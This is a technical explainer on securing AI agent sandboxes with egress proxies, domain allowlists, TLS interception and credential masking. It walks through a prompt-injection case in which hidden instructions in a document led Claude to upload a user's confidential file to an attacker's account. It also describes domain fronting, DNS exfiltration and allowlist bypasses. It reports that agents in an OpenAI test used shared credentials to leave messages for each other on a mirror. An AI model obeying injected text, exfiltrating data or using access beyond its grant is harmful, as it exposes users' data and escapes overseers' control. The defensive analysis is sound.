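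The figures depend on what the browser would have done without interception, and for some older browsers the proxy's connection was better than the browser's own. The measurements also predate TLS 1.3, which removed many of the weak options behind the low grades. They can't be used to estimate how often a proxy built for AI agents in 2026 would weaken a connection. Such a proxy may use a well-maintained TLS library, while some of the older products came with libraries years out of date.

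But a modern protocol doesn't ensure that the proxy checks certificates correctly. In 2024, Berbecaru and colleagues defined 49 tests and ran them on mitmproxy, Squid and two antivirus programs. Most of the tests gave the interceptor a wrong, malformed or unusual certificate, such as one signed with the wrong key, one that named a different website, or one that its issuer had revoked. They concluded that such software needs thorough testing so that it doesn't reduce its users' security.

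Anyone who runs an intercepting proxy for agents can do a small version of this with three test servers: one with an expired certificate, one with a self-signed certificate and one with a certificate for the wrong hostname. The operator adds the servers to the allowlist and has a program in the sandbox connect to each. All three connections should fail. If one succeeds, the proxy is hiding a certificate problem that the program would have caught by itself.

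### The proxy as a target

An intercepting proxy collects in one place the data that TLS would otherwise hide from everyone between the program and the server. *mdTLS* (2023), which proposes a form of TLS that accounts for such devices, notes that devices installed to improve security have become potential targets. It cites a survey in which half of the respondents thought attackers could get their personal information through flaws in these devices. The survey measured concern rather than actual break-ins, but the concern is reasonable because the proxy has to process data from both the agent's code and outside servers, and a flaw in how it reads either could give an attacker control of the proxy.

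Anthropic's guide therefore places a decrypting proxy outside the agent's container. Cowork's proxy is probably an exception, but the danger is limited because it decrypts only Anthropic's traffic and its CA works only in that guest.

Pluto Security points out that in Managed Agents, Anthropic can read any token a program puts in the header of an intercepted request. A customer may trust Anthropic with prompts but not with a company database password, or may have promised its own clients that no third party would see their records. Storing decrypted traffic adds to the risk. McCanna notes that a capture of Claude Code's traffic can expose the user's Anthropic API key, so a debugging file may be as sensitive as the account itself. A proxy can enforce its rules without saving whole requests, and most investigations can start from the host, time, function called and amount of data sent.

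## Deciding by domain name

An egress proxy with a domain allowlist usually decides whether to permit a connection before it can read the requests inside. It compares the destination's host name with the list and refuses the connection if no entry matches. An entry can be an exact name or a wildcard pattern, and it can include a port. Many products also have deny entries, which block hosts that a broader entry would allow.

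A complete check has six steps:

1. The proxy takes the host name and port from the request.
2. It normalises the name. DNS ignores capital letters and permits a dot at the end, so `API.Example.com.` and `api.example.com` are the same host. The proxy converts both to one spelling and refuses anything that isn't a valid name or address.
3. It compares the name with the deny entries and refuses the request if one matches.
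4. It compares the name with the allow entries and refuses the request if none matches. Some products ask the user at this point.
5. It resolves the name and checks the IP address, in case a permitted name leads to a local service.
6. It connects to the address it has just checked, because a second lookup could return a different one.

### One list and seven requests

Suppose an operator writes this list:

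```
deny:   internal.example.com
allow:  *.example.com:443
allow:  pypi.org
allow:  dev.example.net
```

Here the wildcard covers subdomains at any depth but not `example.com` itself, and an entry without a port covers every port.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `API.Example.com`, port 443 | Connects | In lower case, the name matches the wildcard, and it resolves to a public address |
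| `internal.example.com`, port 443 | Refused | The proxy checks the deny entry before the wildcard |
| `api.example.com`, port 8080 | Refused | The name matches, but the port doesn't |
| `example.com`, port 443 | Refused | The wildcard requires a subdomain |
| `203.0.113.7`, port 443 | Refused | No entry contains this address |
| `dev.example.net`, port 443 | Refused | The name is on the list but resolves to 127.0.0.1 |
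| `pypi.org`, port 443, after the operator deletes every entry | Refused | An empty list permits nothing |

The proxy refuses the raw IP address even if `api.example.com` resolves to it, because the program didn't request that name. An operator can permit a range of addresses instead, but this may allow more traffic than intended. In Vercel's sandbox, a policy with permitted ranges and no permitted domains lets programs resolve any host name, according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*. Code can then send data out through DNS lookups, even if the ranges cover only a private network.

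The `pypi.org` entry also permits more than web traffic because it doesn't specify a port. Anthropic documents the same rule for Claude Code, where an entry without a port would permit connections to the SSH port as well as to the website.

IPv6 addresses contain colons, which makes ports ambiguous. The entry `::1:443` could mean port 443 on the address `::1`, or it could be a longer address with no port. Square brackets around the address remove the ambiguity. Without them, Claude Code blocks both readings in a deny list. In an allow list, it accepts only the reading with a port, or drops the entry. This is the right approach, since a misreading can then only remove access. But a deny entry that Claude Code can't parse at all, such as a badly misspelt one, blocks nothing.

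### What a wildcard covers

Products differ in how they match domain names. In Docker's *Policy concepts*, `*.example.com` matches only one level of subdomain, and a separate pattern, `**.example.com`, matches any depth. Modal is a cloud company whose *Networking and security* describes a wildcard that also matches the parent domain, `example.com`, in its sandboxes. Coder, which makes remote development environments, excludes the parent domain, as Vercel does. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents in GitHub Actions, has the broadest rule. According to GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide*, even a plain `example.com` covers every subdomain.

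| Product | Does `example.com` cover `api.example.com`? | Does `*.example.com` cover `example.com`? | Does `*.example.com` cover `v2.api.example.com`? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | No | No | No |
| Vercel | No | No | Yes |
| Coder | No | No | Yes |
| Modal | No | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Because of these differences, copying an allowlist from GitHub to Docker makes requests to subdomains fail, which someone will soon notice. Copying one from Docker to GitHub makes an entry for `example.com` also permit `uploads.example.com`, and no error appears.

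Matching has to compare whole labels, the parts of a name between the dots. Modal gives `evilexample.com` as a name that `*.example.com` doesn't match. A proxy that only checked whether a name ended in "example.com" would accept it, and anyone can register a name like that.

A wildcard in the middle of a name can also match domains that an attacker controls. Vercel accepts `www.*.com`, which matches `www.example.com` and the `www` address of every other .com domain, including any registered later. For sandboxed commands, Claude Code accepts a wildcard only at the start of a name or on its own (`*`). A permission rule for its WebFetch tool can contain `example.*`, but a rule with that pattern applies only to the tool's own fetches, not to shell commands.

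Even people who write these rules can misread a domain name. GitHub's *Network Permissions* gives `raw.githubusercontent.com` as an example of a host that an entry for `github.com` permits. That host isn't a subdomain of `github.com`, so under GitHub's matching rule it needs a separate entry. An example command in GitHub's firewall description lists the two separately.

### Precedence and paths at GitHub and Docker

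GitHub's firewall checks its blocked names first, then its allowed names, and refuses everything else. An operator can therefore allow `*.example.com` but block `internal.example.com`. In Docker, too, a deny entry now always overrides an allow entry, even a more specific one.

In March 2026, Docker still gave priority to the most specific pattern, so an operator could block `*.example.com` but allow `api.example.com`. The same two entries now block `api.example.com` too. Docker has since deprecated the commands that used the old rules, according to its command reference, but an old policy copied into the new tool can block domains it used to allow.

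Most such mistakes block too much, but one can block too little. The March documentation says `*.example.com` matches all subdomains, but the current pattern matches only one level. If an operator allows all traffic by default and copies over an old deny entry for `*.example.com`, the sandbox may be able to reach `v2.api.example.com`. The March documentation also reversed the usual mode names, using "allowlist mode" for a policy that allowed everything except the listed hosts and "denylist mode" for one that blocked everything except the listed hosts.

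GitHub and Docker also support rules narrower than a host name. In the firewall for GitHub's Copilot agent, an entry can be a URL such as `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/`, which, according to GitHub, permits that path and everything below it but not `project-2` on the same host. Docker can also match the HTTP method, so an operator can permit reads from an API without permitting writes. For HTTPS, these rules require a proxy that decrypts the request.

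In Docker, a method and path rule can be the only permission for a host, and the proxy then refuses every other request to that host and any connection it can't inspect. Vercel's path rules instead choose which requests get special treatment, such as an added credential, and requests that match no rule still go to the permitted host. To restrict the host to certain paths, the operator has to add a final rule that rejects everything else. Someone used to Docker's rules could easily leave out this final rule.

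### Permitted names that lead to local addresses

A domain's owner decides which address its name resolves to, and can choose 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. Claude Code's proxy runs outside the sandbox on the user's computer, so when the proxy connects to 127.0.0.1, it reaches that computer. Without an address check, a sandboxed command could use a permitted name to reach a database or debugger there, even though the command's network namespace blocks a direct connection.

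Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code connected to whatever address a permitted name resolved to, according to Anthropic. The proxy now refuses a name that resolves only to local addresses, including the computer's own addresses and the cloud metadata address, 169.254.169.254. The name `localhost` is exempt.

The check still lets a permitted name resolve to a private range such as 10.0.0.0/8, presumably because companies use those ranges for internal sites that an agent may need. The owner of a permitted domain could therefore point it at a machine on the company's internal network. Operators whose agents don't need internal sites should block those ranges separately. The proxy also skips the check when it forwards traffic through a company's own proxy, because the company's proxy does the lookup and therefore needs its own check.

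Developers often give a test site a name such as `myapp.test` and point that name at their own computer. Claude Code blocks the name even if it is on the allowlist, unless the developer also adds the address 127.0.0.1 with the test server's port. Without the port, the entry allows access to every service listening at that address.

In March, Docker's proxy skipped the address check for explicitly permitted hosts to improve performance. This is reasonable if the operator trusts everyone who controls those hosts' DNS records, but it is a bad choice for a long list of domains with many owners, because any owner could change a DNS record to direct the proxy to a local service.

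### Where the proxy gets the name

The first step is to take the domain name from the request, but the destination can appear in four places in a single HTTPS request.

| Source of the name | Who controls it | Who can read it | What it determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONNECT request | The program in the sandbox | The proxy | The host to which the proxy opens a tunnel |
| SNI | The program in the sandbox | Anyone on the path, unless the program uses Encrypted Client Hello | Which certificate the server presents |
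| Host header | The program in the sandbox | The server and an intercepting proxy | Which site on the server handles the request |
| DNS query | The program chooses the name, and the domain's owner sets the answer | The resolver | The address to which a program connects directly |

An ordinary program puts the same name in all four places, but a hostile one can put a permitted name where the proxy looks and a different name elsewhere. The proxy can't tell from any single name where a request will end up, so it has to make sure that the name it checked also determines the connection.

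With a transparent proxy, the program chooses an address before the proxy reads the SNI, and that address may not belong to the domain named in the SNI. Modal avoids this mismatch by resolving the name itself and ignoring the program's address.

Deciding by address alone doesn't work either, because many sites share addresses. According to Docker's release notes, blocking by host name is limited when a permitted host and a denied host have the same IP address.

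With Encrypted Client Hello, a proxy that reads only the SNI, such as Modal's, blocks a permitted site if the shared public name isn't on the list. Adding the public name to the list would fix these errors, but it would also allow every other site that shares the name, because the proxy can't tell those sites apart.

### Domain fronting

In domain fronting, a program gives the proxy a permitted host name but asks for a different site inside the encrypted request. This can work because content delivery networks (CDNs), which serve websites from many locations, often host many customers' sites on the same servers. The proxy opens the connection because the CONNECT request and the SNI both contain the permitted name, but the encrypted Host header contains the other site's name. If the CDN accepts the mismatch, it passes the request to that site.

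Many CDNs reject such requests, as Vercel notes, but the sandbox operator then depends on a check that another company could change without notice. A proxy that resolves names itself doesn't solve the problem, because the connection does go to a server for the permitted name.

To prevent domain fronting, the proxy must decrypt each request and compare its Host header with the domain name it approved. It can then refuse a mismatched request or overwrite the header with the approved name. Vercel's firewall can overwrite the header for any domain where the operator sets a rule to do so. The rule must cover every request to that domain, because requests that don't match its conditions pass through unchanged.

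Domain fronting is inherent only to proxies that relay encrypted traffic without reading it. Docker's March documentation calls it inherent to HTTPS proxying, but the same page lists detection of domain fronting among the abilities an operator loses by exempting a host from decryption.

Without decryption, an operator can reduce the risk by permitting only domains whose servers don't also host other people's sites. This works for a company's own API but not for a public service behind a large CDN. Cowork tunnels traffic to GitHub, PyPI and npm without decrypting it, so it can't check that the Host header matches the permitted domain and relies on those services to reject a mismatch.

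Claude Code's proxy also allows or blocks connections based on the domain name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that this may permit domain fronting. A user can substitute a custom proxy that decrypts traffic, but that proxy must do all the checking itself, because Claude Code's allow and deny lists, approval prompts and local address check no longer apply to traffic sent to it. HTTP and SOCKS have separate proxy ports to configure. If the user replaces only one proxy, a sandboxed command can still use either, so access is only as restricted as the weaker proxy makes it.

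### Two flaws in sandbox-runtime

sandbox-runtime's failure to enforce an empty allowlist, which Anthropic fixed in version 0.0.16, is the subject of INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

A domain filter should refuse connections by default, so an empty allowlist should block every domain. Code that turns on filtering only when it finds an entry leaves the network open when the list is empty. INCIBE scored the flaw's severity at 1.8 out of 10 and GitLab scored it at 2.3, both low ratings for a flaw that could remove the entire network restriction.

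A missing list and an empty list can also mean different things by design. Vercel's firewall gives a sandbox unrestricted access if its owner sets no policy, but an empty policy blocks everything, including DNS. In Cloudflare's sandboxes, setting a list of allowed hosts blocks all others (Cloudflare, 2026). In GitHub Agentic Workflows, leaving out the network setting permits a default set of infrastructure hosts, while an empty setting blocks everything except the agent's connection to its model. An operator who wants no network access should therefore set an empty policy explicitly.

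SecurityWeek reported that the researcher Aonan Guan had found a second flaw. An error in parsing host names let connections bypass Claude Code's allowlist until Anthropic fixed the error in 2026.

A proxy should parse a domain name once, reject it if it isn't valid, and use the same result for both the check and the connection. If two pieces of software parse the original text separately, they can extract different hosts from it, and the proxy may then connect to a host that the check didn't approve.

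Daily Security Review reports that the flaw existed from 20 October 2025 until Claude Code 2.1.88 fixed it on 31 March 2026. Anthropic made no security announcement at the time, and the flaw received no CVE number, which scanning tools use to find known flaws. A company that updated only when its scanner flagged a flaw could have kept a vulnerable version for months.

### How allowlists grow

Cowork's allowlist had 22 entries in early 2026. *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization* found them in a settings file, and the same number appears in a log line from 25 February. They include package registries for JavaScript, Python and Rust, Ubuntu's update servers and Anthropic's own services. Cowork writes and runs code for office workers, and that code needs libraries from the registries. More than 22 hosts are reachable because one entry, `*.anthropic.com`, is a wildcard that matches multiple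 subdomains.

A vendor can also add hosts that the operator doesn't see. When Pluto Security permitted only `api.github.com` in Claude Managed Agents in April 2026, the token that the sandbox sent to the proxy listed seven hosts. Anthropic had added these six:

| Added host | Likely purpose, according to Pluto Security |
|---|---|
| `api.anthropic.com` | Calls to Anthropic's API |
| `api-staging.anthropic.com` | A test version of that API |
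| `artifactory.infra.ant.dev` | Anthropic's internal software registry |
| `sentry.io` | Error reports |
| `statsig.com` | Switching features on and off |
| `statsig.anthropic.com` | The same, under Anthropic's own domain |

The service needs some connections to Anthropic to run. But the configuration that the API returned to the customer omitted six of the seven permitted hosts, so a customer who copied it into a security review would have recorded only one. The permitted hosts also include two outside companies' domains, which need a separate assessment of what someone could send to them.

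Users add entries too, usually because something has failed. Claude Code's list starts empty, and in its ordinary interactive mode it asks the user about each new host. Choosing "Yes" permits the host for the session, and if the user also chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the permission for future sessions. When an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code saves the permission in the user's settings, where it applies to every project. A host approved for one task can therefore stay open during unrelated work. Docker Sandboxes can also hold a request for approval, and an approved host stays permitted until the user removes the rule.

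A blocked request can come from a prompt injection as easily as from a missing dependency, so it doesn't prove that the agent needs the host. The command that caused the request helps the user tell which one it was. GitHub includes both the blocked address and the command in a warning on the pull request, which a reviewer can read after the agent has finished.

Claude Code's auto mode limits the growth of the allowlist by approving hosts for one command at a time. Since version 2.1.271, Claude can attach a list of hosts to a command, for example `registry.npmjs.org` for installing a package. The classifier reviews the command and its hosts together. If it approves them, the approval covers only that command, and Claude Code saves nothing afterwards. Deny entries still apply to the approved hosts.

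This keeps old permissions from accumulating, but each new one depends on a model's judgement. The classifier's 17% miss rate covers overeager actions in general, so its error rate for host lists could be higher or lower. Administrators who don't want to rely on the classifier can lock the allowlist, which makes Claude Code refuse both per-command lists and new approvals. The lock matters even more in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, because commands in that mode can otherwise reach unlisted hosts.

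GitHub Agentic Workflows groups hosts by purpose. For example, `python` covers PyPI and other Python package sources. In strict mode, which is on by default, GitHub rejects an individual entry for `pypi.org` and tells the user to permit `python` instead. This stops users from adding arbitrary domains and prevents the common mistake of permitting PyPI's website but not the separate host that stores its files. But a workflow that needs one registry gets access to the whole group. Docker's default list has the same drawback on a larger scale. Docker warns that its entry for `*.googleapis.com` covers many services besides AI and suggests removing entries that the user doesn't need.

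That happens only if someone reviews the list. The University of Cambridge's guide for its software developers recommends keeping each project's allowlist in the code repository, where a colleague sees every new domain in a merge request. Entries added by command can build up unnoticed on one engineer's computer. Organisations can also restrict who adds entries. Docker ignores users' allow rules once an organisation's policy is active, but still applies their deny rules. GitHub lets repository administrators add hosts by default, but an organisation's owners can turn this off.

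An operator can also shorten the allowlist partway through a task. Vercel's firewall lets the operator change its policy while a sandbox is running, for example to permit package registries during setup and block them before any untrusted code starts. This works well when the agent needs all its downloads at the beginning, but an agent that discovers a missing library halfway through will need the registry again.

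## What permission to reach a domain allows

An allowlist entry names a host, but it usually doesn't restrict what a program can do there. Cowork's list includes `api.anthropic.com` because the product has to call Anthropic's API. In January 2026 a security company showed that this entry also let an attacker collect a user's files.

Until then, Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on which domains the agent could reach. It now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capability, because an agent that can reach a domain can use every function available there.

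### The argument for the capability view

Anthropic draws this conclusion from one case. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The proxy decides by host name, so if it permits one request to a host, it permits every request to that host.
2. The host has functions that accept data as well as functions that return it.
3. At least one of those functions puts the data where an outsider can read it.
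4. Code in the sandbox can use that function, either without logging in or with a key that the outsider supplies.

If all four conditions are true, an agent allowed to reach the host can also send data to outsiders through it. The first is true of any proxy that tunnels HTTPS, and of any that decrypts HTTPS but has no rules about individual requests. The other three depend on the host.

| Host | What it accepts | Who else may read it | Does the argument hold? |
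|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | Prompts and uploaded files | The owner of the account whose key the request contains | Yes |
| Code host | Code, issues and comments | Anyone, or the owner of a private repository | Yes |
| Package registry | New packages from publishers | Anyone who downloads them | Only if publishing uses a permitted host |
| Static documentation site | Only the request itself | The site's operator | Mostly not |

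Whether an allowlist entry for downloading packages also permits publishing them depends on the registry. npm's standard client publishes packages to the same host it downloads them from, so an entry for that host permits both. PyPI accepts uploads at a separate host, `upload.pypi.org`, so exact entries for `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` permit downloads but not publishing.

The filter view is strongest for a documentation site with no accounts or upload forms. But even a request to read a page can carry data in its URL, and websites commonly log requested URLs, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. An attacker usually can't read those logs without running the site, so the third premise fails, although the data has still left the sandbox. OpenAI also warns that a trusted site may redirect a request elsewhere. Such a redirect gets past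 a check that looks only at the first link, but an egress proxy checks each new connection and refuses any to an unlisted host.

Viewing an allowlist entry as a filter matches how the proxy makes decisions, and is close enough for some hosts. For a code host or an API, viewing the entry as a capability better describes what the operator grants. Nobody can review every function of a service as large as GitHub, which can also add new ones at any time. It is more practical for the operator to check whether a stranger could open an account on the host and retrieve data from it.

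### Files sent to another Anthropic account

Anthropic attributes the case to an unnamed third party, but the details match PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Cowork's release. Willison (2026) summarised it on 14 January in a post with the same title.

PromptArmor connected Cowork to a folder of confidential real estate files and gave it a document to help analyse them. The document contained hidden instructions and an API key for an attacker's Anthropic account. When the user asked for the analysis, Claude followed the hidden instructions and used the key to upload a loan estimate to the attacker's account through Anthropic's Files API. Cowork never asked the user for approval. The attacker could then question Claude about the file, which contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

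The model was Claude Haiku, but in a separate test with a different document, PromptArmor got the same result from Claude Opus 4.5, which it considers more resistant to injection. These demonstrations don't show how often the attack would succeed. PromptArmor says the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

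Each network control worked as designed. The upload went through the proxy as required, its destination was on the allowlist, and the API accepted a valid key. Decrypting the request would not have stopped the upload without a rule about whose key the request could contain.

Anthropic says the sandbox worked perfectly, but it also names its custom allowlist proxy as the part that failed and cites the case as a reason to prefer well-tested components. The case is weak evidence for that advice, because the fault was in the allowlist rule. Squid, a proxy that has been in use for decades, would also have let the upload through with the same allowlist.

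### How Anthropic repaired it

Anthropic's fix is a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry that machine's own session token. The proxy rejects the attacker's key, even though the key is still valid at Anthropic.

The proxy also blocks headers that would enable server-side fetches, in which Anthropic's servers download something from an address in the request. The token check can't prevent these fetches, because a request with the correct token could trigger one. The download would bypass Cowork's allowlist, and the address could contain the user's data.

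Anthropic doesn't give a date for the fix, but the copy of coworkd built on 18 January already checked tokens, so the fix probably existed within days of the disclosure.

Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. But the check doesn't have to be inside the guest, because a proxy on the host that handled all of the guest's traffic would also be able to identify those requests. Root access in the guest wouldn't disable that proxy.

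The servers can enforce an account limit if a trusted proxy sends them a list of permitted accounts. Anthropic offers this to companies as Tenant Restrictions. The company's proxy adds a header listing the organisations whose accounts its network may use, and Anthropic refuses requests from any other organisation, including requests made with an API key. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic and, as Anthropic instructs, set the header on every request, replacing any already there, because a program could otherwise supply its own list. On a network with this restriction, Anthropic would have refused PromptArmor's upload, because the key belonged to another organisation.

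Cowork's repair covers only Anthropic's API. Cowork tunnels its GitHub traffic, so the proxy can't check whose GitHub key a request contains.

### Limits by method, path, account and program

An operator whose proxy decrypts requests can permit some of a host's functions and refuse the rest.

The simplest limit is on the HTTP method. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for Codex tasks in OpenAI's cloud that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which clients normally use to read. This setting blocks ordinary uploads, but also some harmless reads, since Git uses POST to fetch code over HTTPS. It is most useful with a long allowlist. Codex has a preset list of about 70 domains for software dependencies, including `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and `google.com`, and PromptArmor warns that the list includes several exfiltration routes that researchers have demonstrated. Users have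 to choose this list, because Codex cuts off the agent's internet access by default once the setup scripts finish.

An agent limited to read-only requests can still send data out in URLs. For links that ChatGPT opens automatically, OpenAI requires the exact URL to appear in an index built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. A URL that contains one user's private data is unlikely to be in the index. If the URL is not in the index, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. The choice of which public page to open can still reveal a little information. The method also suits web browsing better than programming, because many API requests use URLs that no crawler has seen.

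Path rules work well when the path identifies what the operator wants to protect, as in GitHub's example of one project on a company's package server. They would not have stopped the Files API upload, because every customer uploads to the same path and the key determines the account. They also can't separate reading from deleting in GraphQL, a query language for APIs, because clients usually send every operation to one path and describe it in the request body. OpenShell can inspect the GraphQL operation itself, according to NVIDIA. But by default, OpenShell logs requests that break its method and path rules and still forwards them. It blocks them only after an operator switches from `audit` to `enforce`.

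An account limit, such as Cowork's token check, stops uploads to a stranger's account but allows everything the approved account can do. If several people share the account, they may all be able to read what the agent uploads.

OpenShell can also limit which programs reach a host. It identifies the program that owns each connection and records a cryptographic hash of the program's file on first use. If the file later changes, OpenShell refuses the connection. In NVIDIA's example, only `curl` can reach GitHub's API, and only to read. This blocks other programs, but the agent can run `curl` itself. Allowing Python would cover any script the agent writes, and allowing npm would cover publishing packages as well as installing them. OpenShell also accepts connections from programs that a listed program started, so permitting a shell permits everything the shell runs.

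An operator can replace the public package registry with a read-only mirror, a server that supplies copies of packages and refuses uploads. The sandbox's allowlist then doesn't need to include the registry. A mirror can still deliver a malicious package, and if it lacks a requested package, it may pass the name to the public registry.

The mirror also has to be read-only in practice. In 2026, OpenAI tested its models in an environment with an internal mirror, intended to let agents install packages without contacting public registries. The shared credentials that OpenAI supplied also let agents write to the mirror, and agents used them to leave messages for one another, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI later removed the shared credentials from new workloads and restricted the kinds of requests that agents could make.

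### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

Many permitted functions require a key, and an agent that holds the key can leak it. With credential substitution, the agent gets a placeholder and the proxy supplies the real key. Claude Code calls this masking. For a GitHub token, it works as follows, according to Anthropic:

1. The user marks the environment variable `GH_TOKEN` for masking and lists `api.github.com` as the only host that can receive the real token.
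2. Claude Code gives sandboxed commands a placeholder in that variable, with a new one for each session.
3. A GitHub client in the sandbox reads the placeholder and puts it in a request.
4. The proxy checks the host against the domain allowlist and decrypts the request.
5. The proxy finds the placeholder, confirms that this host can receive the secret, and inserts the real token.
6. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub, which accepts the token.

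If the command sends the placeholder to a different host, that host receives a useless string. If the user hasn't turned on decryption, GitHub receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the token stays secret. Leaving out the list of hosts is riskier, because the proxy then supplies the token to every domain on the allowlist. As with the decryption setting, Claude Code ignores masking rules in a repository's own files, because those rules could send the user's token to a host that the repository's author chose.

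Claude Code can also mask a secret within a file, using a pattern the user supplies to find it. On Linux, commands see a copy of the file with a placeholder in place of the secret, while on a Mac they can't read the file at all. If the pattern matches nothing on Linux, Claude Code by default issues a warning and leaves the real file readable, so a small change in the file's format could expose the secret. If the pattern might miss the secret, Anthropic recommends the setting that blocks the file when nothing matches.

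Amazon Web Services (AWS) needs a different method because clients don't send it their secret key. Under its signing scheme, SigV4, the client uses the key to compute a signature over the request, and AWS repeats the calculation to check it. If the client signs with a placeholder key, the signature is wrong, and the proxy can't fix it by replacing text.

Claude Code's proxy instead computes a new signature with the real key. It recognises these requests by the placeholder for the access key ID, a non-secret identifier that the client does send. The user therefore has to mask both the ID and the secret key. If the user masks only the secret key, the proxy doesn't recognise the request, and AWS rejects the signature. The proxy also can't re-sign streaming uploads, presigned URLs (links that contain their own signature) or requests that use a variant called SigV4A. By default, it blocks these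 when their signature was made with a placeholder.

### Vaults in Managed Agents and other products

Claude Managed Agents keeps secrets in vaults outside the sandbox. A vault can hold logins for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. When the agent connects to such a server, a proxy adds the login, so the sandbox doesn't need a placeholder for it. Pluto Security described this arrangement in April 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* later announced support for environment variables, which let command-line programs use placeholders.

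The operator can limit each of these variables to certain hosts. If a variable is instead set to "unrestricted", the environment's network policy is the only limit on where the secret can go, according to Anthropic. If that policy is also unrestricted, the proxy will give the secret to any server that receives the placeholder, including an attacker's.

The operator can also choose where in a request the proxy replaces placeholders with real secrets. By default, it does so in both headers and bodies. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* recommends headers only, because agents often assemble request bodies from the content they are working on. If the proxy also replaces placeholders in bodies, and one ends up in a public comment, the proxy will publish the real secret.

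Vaults don't filter responses. If a program exchanges a stored secret for a temporary access token, the new token arrives in the sandbox unmasked. Anthropic advises operators to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. Vaults also can't compute signatures, so AWS requests that must be signed with the secret fail.

OpenAI's vaults have the same limitation. For signing, OpenAI tells developers to keep the secret in their own application and give the agent a tool that does the signing. OpenAI's host lists accept only exact names, while Anthropic's also accept wildcards. Docker can substitute a custom secret anywhere in traffic to a chosen domain, according to Docker's *Credentials*. This helps when a service expects the secret in the request body, but it carries the risk that leads Anthropic to recommend headers. OpenShell can restrict a secret to a host or to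 certain paths on it.

### Theft and misuse

Credential substitution keeps secrets out of the sandbox, so even an attacker who fully controls Claude's reasoning can't read them. Pluto Security considers vaults the strongest security property of Managed Agents for this reason. The attacker can still get Claude to misuse the permissions it already has, including the access those secrets give.

Suppose an agent follows hidden instructions to delete a GitHub repository. The agent sends the request with a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token. If the token permits deletion and no rule blocks the request, GitHub deletes the repository, even though the attacker never had the token.

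Stealing a token is usually worse than misusing it through the egress proxy, because the thief can use it from another computer after the agent has stopped, until it expires or someone revokes it. The thief's requests don't pass through the proxy, so its rules and logs don't cover them. Misuse through the proxy normally ends with the session, and the proxy can restrict and record it.

The Files API case involved neither kind of harm to the user's secrets. The attacker supplied the key, so masking all the user's keys would not have stopped the attack.

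Masking could have helped in Anthropic's phishing exercise, in which Claude read a file of AWS credentials and sent out its contents. On Linux, a sandboxed command would have found only placeholders in a properly masked file. But the employee would have needed to list the file beforehand, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect. Masking also applies only to sandboxed commands, so Claude Code's own file-reading tool, which runs outside the sandbox, can read the real file unless a permission rule blocks it.

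To limit misuse, an operator can give the proxy a credential with fewer permissions. A read-only GitHub token can't delete a repository, whatever the agent requests. Cowork applies this idea to Anthropic's own service. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine gets a session token with reduced permissions, which can be revoked without affecting the user's login.

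## Agent activity and settings that the layers miss

The three layers restrict the programs an agent runs inside its sandbox. But an agent also has tools that run elsewhere, such as a browser on the user's computer, and their traffic may pass through one layer or none.

The table covers a local Cowork session whose agent loop runs on the host, and Claude Code with its sandbox turned on. A tool server is a program that gives the agent extra tools, usually through MCP. A hook is a command that runs automatically at a set point, such as the start of a session. Telemetry is usage and error data that an application sends to its maker.

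| Action | Where it runs in Cowork | Layers in Cowork | Where it runs in Claude Code | Layers in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | The guest | All three, but the proxy decrypts only Anthropic's traffic | The sandbox | No direct access, and the allowlist; decryption is optional |
| Web fetch | The desktop application on the host | Allowlist | Outside the sandbox | None; permission rules apply |
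| Web search | Anthropic's servers | None | Outside the sandbox | None; permission rules apply |
| Browser or desktop control | The user's own Chrome and desktop | None | The user's own desktop | None; the user approves each application |
| Local tool server | The host | None | Outside the sandbox | None |
| Remote tool server | The provider's servers | None | The provider's servers | None |
| Hook | Probably the host, with the agent loop | None | Outside the sandbox | None |
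| Telemetry | The host | None | Outside the sandbox | None |

Only shell commands are subject to all three layers, so how much of Cowork's activity they cover depends on the task. The layers cover nearly everything Cowork does when it writes a script to clean up a folder of spreadsheets, but almost nothing when it fills in web forms through Chrome.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's list of allowed domains doesn't limit its WebFetch tool. But a saved rule that lets WebFetch read a site also lets sandboxed shell commands reach it, so allowing Claude to read a forum also allows a script to post there. Administrators can restrict this with `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which makes the sandbox accept only domains from the organisation's settings.

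Pluto Security found that web searches in Cowork go through Anthropic's infrastructure and that the guest never contacts a search engine. The allowlist therefore can't stop a search query that contains private data. An attacker normally couldn't read the query, so the greater danger is probably the results, which bring strangers' text into the model's context.

### Tool servers, hooks and telemetry

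Cowork's local tool servers used to run in the virtual machine. Anthropic moved them to the host because they were hard to audit in the virtual machine, broke when it updated, and sometimes needed a database or another program on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to permit.

Suppose a company installs a local tool server that sends email. The agent reads a document with a hidden instruction to email a contract to a stranger. It calls the tool, and the tool server sends the email over its own connection from the host. The email bypasses the virtual machine's network, so the allowlist there doesn't block it.

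Anthropic also says that tool calls in Claude Code and Cowork pass through proxies that enforce network and file policy and can inspect what the tools return. This seems to conflict with its Claude Code documentation, which says local tool servers run with the user's full access. Both can be true if the proxy sits between the agent and the tool, where it could refuse a call or screen the result but wouldn't control connections the tool server opens itself.

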